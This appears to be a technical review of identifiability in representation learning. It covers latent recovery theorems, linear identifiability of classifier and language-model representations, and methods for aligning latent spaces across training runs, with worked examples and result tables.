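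The proof uses the fact that the density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. Near a suitable data point, two competing decoders are both affine, so the two priors match there up to an affine change of coordinates. They therefore match everywhere up to the same change. If the decoder is also continuous and never maps two latents to the same output, the latents themselves are identifiable up to an affine map. Continuity is needed to rule out maps such as the one that flips the sign of z₂ only where z₁ is negative, which preserves a standard Gaussian and is affine on each side of the line z₁ = 0 but is discontinuous across it.

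With a single standard Gaussian cluster, the remaining maps are orthogonal. The twist is not among them because it is curved everywhere. To rule out rotations as well, Kivva and colleagues assume that the latents are independent within each cluster and that each latent's variance changes by a different factor between some pair of clusters. This is the example with variances (1, 1) and (4, 1), except that the model must infer the two conditions instead of being given them. Under these assumptions, only reordering, rescaling and shifts remain.

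Neither a mixture prior nor a piecewise affine decoder is enough alone to identify the latent space. Any two mixture priors can generate the same data if the decoder is unrestricted, and so can two quite different piecewise affine decoders if the prior is unrestricted. When Kivva and colleagues trained a VAE with a mixture prior ten times on images of handwritten digits, the runs produced largely the same latent space but with different axes. The MCC between runs was about 0.7 for individual latents and 0.91 to 0.94 after linear alignment.

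### Ten models of a suspension bridge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, applied the two-condition idea to systems that move continuously under random forces. They describe the latents with a stochastic differential equation,

dz = f(z) dt + G dW,

where f is the systematic motion, or drift, dW is random noise and G sets its strength. The sensors record an unknown smooth, invertible function of z. Two regimes share the same drift but differ in noise, as when a bridge keeps its structure while the wind becomes more turbulent. In both regimes the noise must act independently on each latent, and its variance must change by a different factor for each latent.

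Two regimes are enough because the noise covariance can be determined from a continuous path at every point it visits, not only as an average over the data. After rescaling, the first regime restricts the map between two solutions at each point to a rotation, and the second restricts it further to a signed permutation. A smooth map cannot jump between permutations, so the same one applies everywhere. The map also cannot stretch a latent nonlinearly, because the strength of the noise would then depend on the latent's value. Only reordering, rescaling and possibly a constant shift remain.

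In simulations with five latents and nonlinear drift, the MCC with the true latents was 0.998 when the variances changed by different factors. It was 0.753 when they all changed by the same factor and 0.733 with only one regime.

Wang and colleagues then trained models with five latents on 16 channels of acceleration data from the Hardanger Bridge in Norway. They divided the recordings into low and high turbulence at similar wind speeds. The true latents are unknown, so they compared all 45 pairs of models trained from ten different seeds.

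| Regime labels | Average MCC between seeds |
|---|---|
| Low and high turbulence | 0.806 |
| One regime | 0.660 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.601 |

The comparison with shuffled labels is the most informative, because it keeps the two-regime training and removes only the physical difference. The learned noise variances typically differed between regimes by a factor of about 2.2 with the real labels, but by only about 0.4% after shuffling. The regime labels clearly make the latents more reproducible. But an MCC of 0.806 is well short of the near-perfect agreement in the simulations, and the controls show that latents can score above 0.6 even with no difference between regimes to determine them.

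### Assumptions that the data cannot check

The main objection to these theorems is that we usually cannot test their assumptions using the data they are meant to explain. Reversing the rotation example shows the problem. Suppose a disc's size and brightness are uncorrelated with variance 1 in one condition, but have variance 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6 in another. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, then have variances (1, 1) in the first condition and (4, 1) in the second, with no correlation in either. A model that assumes uncorrelated latents in both conditions will fit perfectly and return the sum and difference instead of size and brightness.

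This is always possible with two conditions, because for any two covariance matrices, some linear change of coordinates makes both diagonal. The bridge model has the same weakness, since if the noise acting on the true latents is correlated, a linear mixture of them satisfies the model's assumptions equally well. Usually no single change of coordinates makes three covariance matrices diagonal, so a third condition could reveal the error, but passing that test would not prove the assumption true. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), a study of health records, explains that data may be able to refute a hypothesis but can never confirm it if an equivalent model exists in which the hypothesis is false.

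Experiments with known factors show that methods for recovering latent factors can fail on real data. Gamella and colleagues photographed a coloured light source through two rotating polarisers, controlling three colour intensities and two angles. A supervised network could recover all five settings, so the images contained the necessary information. A method based on interventions reached an MCC of 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator, but only 0.285 on real photographs. Its theory assumes a deterministic mixing function or at most additive noise, whereas the noise in the photographs also depends on the polarisers. Methods based on multiple views and on time series did not recover the factors consistently either.

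*CausalVerse* (2025) tested methods on simulated scenes that did not satisfy all of the methods' assumptions. On four sets of images, one contrastive method's latents predicted the true factors with an R² of at least 0.96, but its MCC was between 0.29 and 0.63. The method was designed to identify only blocks of latents, so its encoder kept the information without separating the factors.

An identifiability theorem can be useful even if its assumptions hold only approximately, as long as its conclusion then holds approximately too. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, prove such a result for mixing functions that almost preserve distances locally. They measure how far the function's matrix of derivatives is from a rotation, on average over the latent space. If that deviation is small, the latents are identifiable up to a linear map and a small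 error, and independent non-Gaussian latents can then be recovered approximately.

Buchholz and Schölkopf also show that the theorem for piecewise affine decoders is not robust in this way. Such decoders can approximate any continuous decoder, including one that contains a twist, as closely as we like. In one experiment, they generated data with a piecewise linear approximation of a twist and started a VAE from the correct encoder and decoder. During training, the VAE moved away from the correct solution to a simple orthogonal map of the data. The mixing was identifiable in theory, but the evidence for it was too weak to overcome the network's bias towards simple functions.

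IMA seems to tolerate moderate violations of its assumption. Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, mixed five sources with random networks of 2 to 20 layers, which violate the assumption more as they get deeper. Penalising the IMA contrast improved recovery of the sources, although the benefit became unclear beyond about 10 layers. Ordinary penalties on the weights did not have the same effect. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) proves exact recovery of groups of latents when the error in the assumed structure is below a threshold, and bounds the recovery error above it. Such bounds help only if we know roughly how badly the assumptions fail, which is hard to estimate without knowing the true mixing.

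Agreement between seeds is easier to check. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, so if seeds differ by more than the maps a theorem allows, something has failed. This happened in the polariser experiment, where five seeds gave very different causal graphs. But agreement is not enough to establish accuracy, as the discs' size and brightness showed. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the bridge result as evidence of reproducibility rather than accuracy. To test accuracy, they would need to compare the latents with vibration modes that engineers have established independently.

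## Classifiers and language models: representations fixed up to a linear map

If two classifiers or two language models predict the same probabilities, then under a mild condition their last-layer latents are the same up to an invertible linear map. This is statistical rather than structural identifiability. It is a weaker result than theorems about recovering sources, but unlike them it requires no assumption about how the data arose.

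Most of these models compute their predictions in the same way. A network f turns the input x into a latent vector f(x) with M numbers, and each label y has its own vector g(y), stored in the final weight matrix. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a language model, x is the text so far and the labels are the tokens that could come next.

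### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, gave a short proof. Taking logarithms gives log p(y | x) = f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x). The unknown Z(x) may differ between models, but it disappears if we subtract the same equation for a reference label y₀:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the log-odds of y against y₀. A second model, f′ and g′, with the same probabilities has the same log-odds, so

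f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

There is one such equation for every label. We now choose M labels whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent and make these vectors the columns of a matrix B. The second model's difference vectors for the same labels form B′. Together the equations read Bᵀf(x) = B′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = B⁻ᵀB′ᵀ.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so the same linear map relates the two models' latents for every input. A is invertible if the second model's difference vectors are also linearly independent. A⁻ᵀ then relates the two models' difference vectors, which keeps the dot products equal.

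For example, suppose two classifiers, each with a two-dimensional latent, assign the same probabilities to a disc being on the left, on the right or at the top. For one image, the log-odds of "right" and "top" against "left" are 2 and 1. If the first model's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its latent must be (2, 1). If the second model's are (1, 1) and (0, 2), its latent (z₁, z₂) must satisfy z₁ + z₂ = 2 and 2z₂ = 1, which gives (1.5, 0.5). The first model's latent is (z₁ + z₂, 2z₂) for every image, because both latents are invertible linear functions of the same log-odds.

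Many language models apply RMSNorm just before the final matrix, which restricts the linear map further. Once the norm's gains are multiplied into that matrix, all latents have the same length in both models. A linear map that preserves the length of sufficiently varied vectors must be orthogonal, so the latents of two such models with identical predictions differ only by a rotation or reflection.

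Real models never match exactly, so Roeder and colleagues measured how closely they match using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds linear combinations of two sets of latents that correlate as strongly as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two sets. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two latents, it rose close to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For CPC, a self-supervised method that predicts one part of an image from another, the mean correlation increased with training time, data and network width.

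They also compared four pretrained GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers were, as the theorem suggests. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because the four models have different numbers of latents and predict different probabilities.

### Too few labels, or different numbers of latents

The requirement of enough independent difference vectors is called the diversity condition, and it needs at least M + 1 labels. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 latents and about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough labels. An image classifier may have too few. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, but with the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image set, the difference vectors span at most nine dimensions.

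In the disc classifier, a third latent would have no effect on the log-odds if both difference vectors had a third coordinate of 0. One network could store the disc's brightness in that latent and another the square of its horizontal position, and their predictions would still be the same.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) describes exactly what remains identifiable in such cases. Let F be the span of the latents and G the span of the difference vectors. Projecting G onto F gives the part of the latent space that affects the predictions, and projecting F onto G gives the corresponding part for the label vectors. The two parts have the same dimension, which the paper calls the model's effective complexity.

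Two models predict the same probabilities if and only if these parts of their latents and label vectors are related by invertible linear maps that preserve the dot products. Such models may have different numbers of latents but must have the same effective complexity. Outside these parts, the latents can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

This helps explain why different language models share certain linear patterns. A well-known example is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such differences are parallel, within the part that matters, if and only if

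log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for some nonzero constant β and every text x. The equation involves only probabilities, so the pattern holds in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Outside the relevant part, the differences may point in unrelated directions.

Marconato and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about linear probes. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and the latent after the question is a linear function of the latent before it, plus a constant. A linear probe on the earlier latent can then predict the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the directions involved lie in the parts that affect predictions, every model with the same probabilities has this linear relation between the two latents. The theorem does not explain why a language model would have it, but Marconato and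 colleagues suggest that regularities in human writing are the likely source.

All of this assumes that the two models make identical predictions. Perfect training would ensure this if both models could represent the true distribution of text. They can't do so exactly, because the formula gives every possible text a positive probability and some sequences never occur. Nelson and colleagues show that the models don't need to match the true distribution, as long as a single distribution minimises the loss and both models can reach it.

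### Nearly equal predictions with different latents

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' predictions can be close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence even when their latents are not nearly linearly related. For one input, the KL divergence is the sum over labels of p log(p/p′), where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities. It is closely related to the usual training loss.

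A simple case of their construction has two latents and four labels. In the first model, the label vectors have length ρ and point east, north, west and south, in that order. Each image's latent has length 1 and points the same way as the vector of its correct label. The second model swaps the directions of the last two label vectors, so that the third points south and the fourth west, and the latents of images with those labels change direction to match.

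| Correct label | Latent in model 1 | Latent in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Third | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Fourth | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

A linear map that fits the first two rows must be the identity, but the identity does not fit the other two. The best linear map explains only half of the variance.

Both models give the correct label the same probability, and they differ only in how they rank the wrong labels. For an image with the third label, the first model gives the second label a score of 0 and the first label a score of −ρ, while the second model reverses these scores. The KL divergence for every image is

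ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)),

which is about 0.13 for ρ = 3 and 0.0005 for ρ = 10. Increasing ρ makes the predictions as similar as we like without moving any latents.

The KL divergence weights each log ratio by the label's probability, so very unlikely labels contribute little. But the linear identifiability proof uses the log-odds of all the chosen labels equally. With ρ = 10, the log-odds of two wrong labels differ by 10 between the two models, although neither label has a probability above 0.00005.

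Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme version. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the latents never exceeded 0.001. They also show that near-perfect training does not guarantee near-identifiability. If every training input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss even though no linear map relates their latents.

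Something similar happened in real classifiers when a ResNet-18 with only two latents was trained on CIFAR-10 several times. Images of the same class formed clusters, but the order of the clusters varied between runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

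The KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example shows that equally good models can have different latents, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can. Different latents are also more likely in two dimensions, because ten clusters arranged in a ring must have particular neighbours. In nine dimensions, all ten clusters could be equally far apart, and an orthogonal map could then undo any reordering.

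### A distance that counts unlikely labels

Nielsen and colleagues propose a different measure of closeness, the log-likelihood variance distance. It works with log probabilities and does not weight them by how likely a label is:

1. For each label, divide its log probability by the standard deviation, over inputs, of its log-odds against the reference label. Do this separately in each model.
2. Subtract the second model's result from the first's, and take the standard deviation of this difference over inputs. Do the same for the reference label, with the same divisors.
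3. Repeat the procedure with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged.
4. Take the largest value found. Two further terms, with a small weight, compare the divisors themselves and make the result a true distance.

If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the latents is at most 2Mε. Once each model's latents are expressed through its difference vectors and every coordinate is scaled to variance 1, the dissimilarity is 1 minus an average covariance between matched directions. It is 0 for two models with the same predictions. In the simulation with growing ρ, the KL divergence almost vanished but the new distance stayed near 1.32, correctly indicating that the latents were different.

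The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two latents and 0.00065 for the 768 latents of the smallest GPT-2. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models had a distance of about 1.55, far above the 0.25 limit. The theorem also requires computing the distance over all labels except one. Nielsen and colleagues expect a tighter bound is possible.

The researchers trained networks from 20 random seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in the plane, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. As width increased, the distance between predictions and the dissimilarity of the latents both decreased in mean and spread. The two measures were related even where the bound was too loose to be informative, which suggests that the distance is relevant to these small networks.

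### Layers followed by nonlinear layers

The linear theorem applies only to latents that feed directly into the final dot product. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to latents that pass through further nonlinear layers, such as those of an autoencoder. Their extension assumes that all optimal solutions give the same output for every input. This is reasonable for squared error, because the best possible prediction is the conditional mean, which is unique.

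The theorem also limits how far g may distort distances. Two nearby latents at distance d must produce outputs whose distance lies between d/(1 + L) and (1 + L)d. If L = 0, g preserves distances locally. For any two optimal solutions, there is then a rigid map U, meaning an orthogonal map plus a shift, such that

‖f′(x) − U(f(x))‖ ≤ c√(2L + L²) Δ

for essentially every input. Δ is the largest distance between any two latents, and c depends only on the number of latents.

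The proof applies the first solution's g and then the inverse of the second's, which gives a map T from one latent space to the other. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². No distance in the latent space exceeds Δ, so none changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. By a known theorem in geometry, a map that almost preserves distances is close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly. For the proof to work, g must also be smooth and give different outputs for different latents, and the latents must fill a convex region so that limits on local distortion add up along straight lines.

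For the disc images, the condition excludes distance and angle as latents. Rotating a disc one degree about the corner moves it ten times as far when it is 50 pixels away as when it is 5 pixels away, so no choice of units makes L small. Horizontal and vertical position do not have this problem.

### Removing the rotation with ICA

Linear ICA can remove most of the remaining linear ambiguity after training. As with mixed sources, whitening leaves only an orthogonal map between two runs. ICA then finds, separately for each run, the axes along which the latents are least Gaussian. If the second run's latents are a rotated copy of the first's, these axes rotate with them, so both runs get the same coordinates apart from order and sign.

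For this purpose, ICA's contrast function, which measures non-Gaussianity, only needs a single best set of axes, up to order and sign, and a clear drop around them. The latents do not have to be independent. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the original latents agree up to a linear map and an error ε, the ICA coordinates agree up to a signed permutation and an error Kε + K′ε². Both constants grow as the peak of the contrast function becomes flatter, and with Gaussian latents there is no peak.

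Recovering the true factors also requires that they be independent and non-Gaussian, that the process that turns them into data nearly preserve distances, and that the autoencoder reconstruct its inputs perfectly. Even simple images may not preserve distances well. If a white square varies in position and size, a small movement changes the image twice as much for a large square as for one a quarter as wide.

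### Tests on trained models

Nelson and colleagues first tested the distortion theorem on pairs of autoencoders with two latents, trained on handwritten digits. The weight matrices were orthogonal, so distortion came only from the activation function, which multiplied negative values by a number α between 0 and 1. As α approached 1, the measured distortion shrank and the latents of the two runs agreed more closely up to a rigid map, even though the less distorting networks reconstructed the digits less well. Agreement is expected at α = 1, where the network is linear, but the results at intermediate values also support the predicted trend.

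They then compared pairs of pretrained models: two training runs of the language model Pythia-160M, two pairs of masked autoencoders (which reconstruct missing parts of images), and two ResNet-18 classifiers. The table gives the average distance between matched latents, divided by Δ, after applying the best map of each kind. They applied ICA to each model separately, without access to the pairing, and then matched the resulting coordinates by order and sign.

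| Pair | Signed permutation | Rigid map | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Without using the other model, ICA achieved between 25% and 59% of the best rigid map's improvement over a signed permutation, but it left much of the rotation unresolved.

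The other results in the table fit the theory less well. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, yet its error of 0.131 is more than twice that of either pair of masked autoencoders. For the masked autoencoders, a linear map reduces the error of the best rigid map by more than half, so their latent spaces differ by substantial stretching as well as rotation. The researchers also fitted and evaluated the maps on the same data, which favours linear maps because they have more free parameters than rigid ones.

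In a test of disentanglement, applying ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on four image sets with known factors raised their average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65. Modularity measures how far each latent follows a single factor. The best of three specialised methods averaged 0.59. On photographs of a real robot arm, ICA raised modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44. On one set of simple rendered scenes, a method with discrete latents scored higher than ICA, at 0.95 against about 0.78. These are best-case scores, because the researchers used the known factors to choose the training settings.

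The last test used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes the cells, but images also vary between laboratory plates for technical reasons. Classifiers trained to distinguish altered from unaltered cells were tested on plates not used in training. Their AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, averaged over six genes, was 0.690 for the original latents, 0.717 after whitening, 0.703 after whitening and a random rotation, and 0.733 after whitening and ICA.

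The classifiers were collections of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. Their performance therefore depends on the axes, even though a rotation preserves all the information. This makes the random rotation the right control, and the comparison suggests that the ICA axes separate biological from technical variation better than arbitrary axes do. But the experiment used only one trained model, so it does not test whether another run would give the same axes.

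### How strict the distortion condition is

The error bound is informative only if g preserves small distances almost exactly. For three latents, c is about 18.8. With L = 0.01, meaning that no small distance changes by more than about 1%, the bound is 2.7Δ, which is uninformative because it is wider than the latent space. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of Δ would require L below 0.000014, and c is larger with more latents. Two runs can agree much better than the bound guarantees, as the pretrained models did, but the theorem does not explain why.

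Nelson and colleagues argue that common training techniques push networks towards dynamical isometry, where the matrix of derivatives stretches every direction by a factor close to 1. Weight decay and residual connections both do this to some extent. But even if all the factors lay between 0.9 and 1.1, the bound for three latents would be about 9Δ. Distortion can also accumulate with depth, so thirty layers that each stretch distances by 1% can stretch them by 35% in total.

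The condition suits autoencoders better than classifiers. An autoencoder has to reproduce every visible difference between its inputs, so its decoder cannot map the latents of different images to the same output. A classifier works better if it ignores differences that do not affect the label. For example, if its later layers shrink the direction that represents a disc's brightness almost to zero, L becomes very large, and the predictions hardly constrain that direction in the earlier latents.

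The theorem requires exactly equal outputs, which causes a problem when it is applied to the earlier layers of language models and classifiers. Nelson and colleagues treat the last hidden layer as the output, but equal predictions determine that layer only up to a linear map. If the layers between the earlier latents and the last hidden layer left their input unchanged, L would be 0 and the theorem would imply a rigid match. Yet the earlier latents would be the same as the last-layer ones, which two models can stretch differently. The argument works if the log-odds are the output instead, since equal predictions fix them exactly. The final weight matrix must then satisfy the distortion condition too, along with all the layers before it. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in large networks, and for the pretrained models they measured only how well the latents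 agreed.

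## Aligning two latent spaces with a fitted map

Equal predictions guarantee a linear map between two models' last-layer latents, but most comparisons involve models that predict different things, or layers that no theorem covers. Researchers then fit a map to the latents and measure how well it works:

1. Run both models on the same inputs and record the latents at one layer of each.
2. Subtract each model's average latent, so that a constant shift does not count as a difference.
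3. Choose a class of maps, such as signed permutations, orthogonal maps or all linear maps.
4. Find the best map in that class using one part of the inputs.
5. Apply it to the remaining inputs and calculate R², the share of the variance in the second model's latents that the mapped latents explain.

R² is 1 when the map predicts the latents perfectly, 0 when it does only as well as always predicting the average latent, and negative when it does worse than that.

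The last step needs fresh inputs because a large map can fit almost any targets. A linear map between 768-dimensional latents has 589,824 entries and can send 768 linearly independent latents to any targets, including the second model's latents in shuffled order. For language models, the fresh inputs should come from documents not used to fit the map, since neighbouring tokens often have similar latents.

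### Finding the best rotation

Let A and B hold the centred latents of the two models, with one row per input. Procrustes alignment looks for the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖AQ − B‖². Since Q preserves lengths, expanding the square gives

‖AQ − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(QᵀAᵀB),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so we need to make the trace as large as possible.

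The singular value decomposition writes AᵀB as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂, … that are never negative. If M = VᵀQᵀU, the trace equals σ₁M₁₁ + σ₂M₂₂ + …. M is orthogonal too, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is at most σ₁ + σ₂ + …. It reaches this value when M is the identity, which gives

Q = UVᵀ.

Suppose four inputs have latents (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) in one model, and (0, 3), (0, −3), (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in the other. AᵀB then has rows (0, 6) and (−8, 0), so its singular values are 8 and 6. The best Q is a quarter turn, which sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 2) to (−2, 0). The remaining squared error is 10 + 26 − 2 × 14 = 8, so R² is 1 − 8/26, or 0.69. A general linear map can also stretch the first direction threefold, which raises R² to 1. Comparing the two scores separates the effect of rotation from that of stretching.

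Squared error gives most weight to directions with high variance. A few large coordinates, like those Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream, can therefore dominate both the fit and its score. In directions with almost no variance, the singular values are close to zero and noise largely determines Q.

### Finding matching coordinates

A rotation usually spreads each coordinate over all the others, so it doesn't match individual coordinates of one model to those of another. For that we need a signed permutation, which pairs each coordinate i of the first model with a coordinate π(i) of the second and gives the pair a sign sᵢ. Let C = AᵀB, so that Cᵢⱼ measures how coordinate i of the first model varies with coordinate j of the second. The squared error is smallest when the sum of sᵢC_{i,π(i)} is largest. The best sign for any pair is the sign of its entry in C, so we only need to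 find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total |C|. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly without trying every pairing.

Older methods usually maximise the sum of the matched entries of C without allowing sign flips. This suits LayerNorm models, but an RMSNorm model computes the same function after a sign flip in any coordinate. Suppose C has rows (0.1, −0.9) and (0.8, 0.2). Without sign flips, keeping the order scores 0.3 and swapping scores −0.1, so the algorithm keeps the order. With sign flips, keeping the order still scores 0.3 but swapping scores 1.7, so the algorithm swaps.

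Sweeney proves that more data does not fix this failure. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two have flipped signs, matching without signs pairs every flipped coordinate wrongly in the limit, because its true partner has the most negative entry in its row. With random signs, about half the coordinates are flipped. Sweeney applied known signed permutations to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tried to recover them from the latents. Matching without signs recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of the pairs. Matching with signs recovered all of them and needed between 22 and 500 tokens, depending on the model.

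Sweeney then moved a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes that adapts a model to one task, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to a relabelled copy. The adapter classified the sentiment of film reviews with 0.945 accuracy in the original model. In the copy, it scored 0.944 after the correct signed permutation, 0.622 with no correction and 0.523 after a reordering that ignored the signs. The copy scored 0.525 without an adapter, so ignoring the signs removed the adapter's whole benefit. The copy was constructed to have an exact map to the original, so these tests confirm only the transfer rules.

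### Shared ancestry and separate pretraining

Models that descend from the same pretrained model usually keep its coordinates. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of the base Qwen2.5-1.5B to those of a version trained further on mathematics, 96.2% were matched to the coordinate with the same index. In such cases, applying a fitted map can increase error. Sweeney tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each latent vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. When the base model's autoencoder was applied to the mathematics model's latents, the squared error, as a fraction of the latents' variance, was 0.673 with no map, 0.942 after a fitted signed permutation and 1.115 after a fitted rotation.

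Small matching errors also accumulate over a series of checkpoints. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of two language models, fine-tuned them for 1,500 steps, and matched successive checkpoints. Fine-tuning left the original relabelling valid, so any error came from the matching. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, combining the successive maps recovered 91.1% of the coordinates across runs, compared with 60.3% for matching the final checkpoints directly. For Llama-3.2-1B, combining the maps recovered 66.9%, and direct matching recovered 70.3%. In one Llama run, two bad matches out of 750 reduced the final recovery to 0.29%.

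Latent spaces from separate pretraining runs are much harder to align. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 70,656 latent vectors and tested them on held-out text.

| Map | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| None | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Orthogonal | 0.146 |
| Linear, with a penalty on large weights | 0.467 |

The first four maps cannot shrink a vector, so applying them to unrelated latents of equal total variance would give an R² of about −1. The signed permutation does only slightly better. The penalised linear map can shrink its predictions where the relation is weak, which may explain part of its lead. It leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. The two models belong to successive generations, so they may differ in more than their seeds.

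A few coordinates did seem to correspond. Between the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of the same two generations, 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign on three kinds of text, and ten of these had a negative sign. Sweeney pushed each of the ten by eight standard deviations in one model, pushed its partner in the other, and compared the changes in the output scores. The average correlation was 0.185 with the fitted sign, −0.010 with the sign removed and 0.022 for a random coordinate. The signs evidently matter, but even the best-matched coordinates have rather different effects. Shuffling the tokens also gave about 50% negative signs, so a large share of them is not evidence of a real correspondence.

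Sweeney also trained two 10-million-parameter models on the same text from different seeds and blended their weights in varying proportions. The loss rose to 1.68 above the level expected from the two models alone. Matching the models' coordinates before blending reduced this excess to 0.66 when the matching ignored signs and to 0.42 when it included them. Coordinate matching therefore captures part of the relation between small models trained from different seeds.

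### McCann's rotations between seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained transformers have the same features in randomly rotated coordinates. McCann studied a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks sequences of brackets, and nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random seeds.

For each kind of model, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed and applied it to the latents of other seeds, with and without a Procrustes rotation. The scores below are the share of variance the autoencoder reconstructed, and the ranges are across layers. The small transformers in the table share no weights.

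| Model | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The contrast with Sweeney's R² of 0.146 for an orthogonal map is smaller than it looks, because Sweeney compared the rotated latents with the other model's latents for the same text, whereas McCann compared the rotated latents with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. McCann's score can therefore be high even if the rotated latents differ from the first model's latents.

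McCann's baseline shows that this test is easy to pass. In a version of the small transformer whose seeds shared their input and output weights, the autoencoder reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the latents. The noise contains no features, so the rotation may achieve most of the recovery just by aligning the directions of high variance. A natural control is to fit the rotation to latents from mismatched tokens, though the score might partly recover even then, because the largest singular directions of AᵀB tend to follow each model's high-variance directions. McCann reports neither this control nor one with untrained networks. The paper also doesn't mention a held-out split, but overfitting is probably a smaller problem. A 512-dimensional rotation has about 131,000 free parameters, and the Pythia sample contained 65,536 latent vectors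 with 512 coordinates each.

Comparing the activity of individual features is a stricter test. McCann ran the autoencoder on two seeds' latents for the same text and correlated each feature's strength between the two. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 without rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. The rotation helps, but even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for less than a fifth of the variance, so the dictionary does not work in the second model as it did in the first.

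### Is the rotation random?

McCann also argues that the fitted rotation R behaves like a uniformly random one. For Pythia-70m, which has 512 dimensions, R's distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖, averaged 31.99, and a random rotation would give about √(2 × 512) = 32. The eigenvalues of R, which lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, were spread around it as evenly as those of random rotations.

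Many highly structured maps would pass both tests. In d dimensions, ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), so a distance of 32 only means that the trace is close to zero. One example is the map that shifts every coordinate by one position and moves the last coordinate to position 1. Its trace is zero, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are 512 evenly spaced points on the unit circle. McCann separately compared R with the nearest permutation, which rules out a plain reordering like this one but not other structured maps. Noise also affects R in the low-variance directions, which would make R look more random than the relation between the features.

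The distance still indicates how closely two frames are related. It was 16.8 between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of 0.72 in R. By this measure, runs with different seeds are far less closely related than two checkpoints of the same run.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with unrelated frames. McCann trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each seed and compared their decoder columns, each of which is one direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. In Pythia-70m, the best-matching columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. If the frames were unrelated, the closest of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated frames. But the decoder reconstructs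 the latents by adding up its columns, so if the latents rotate, the columns should rotate too.

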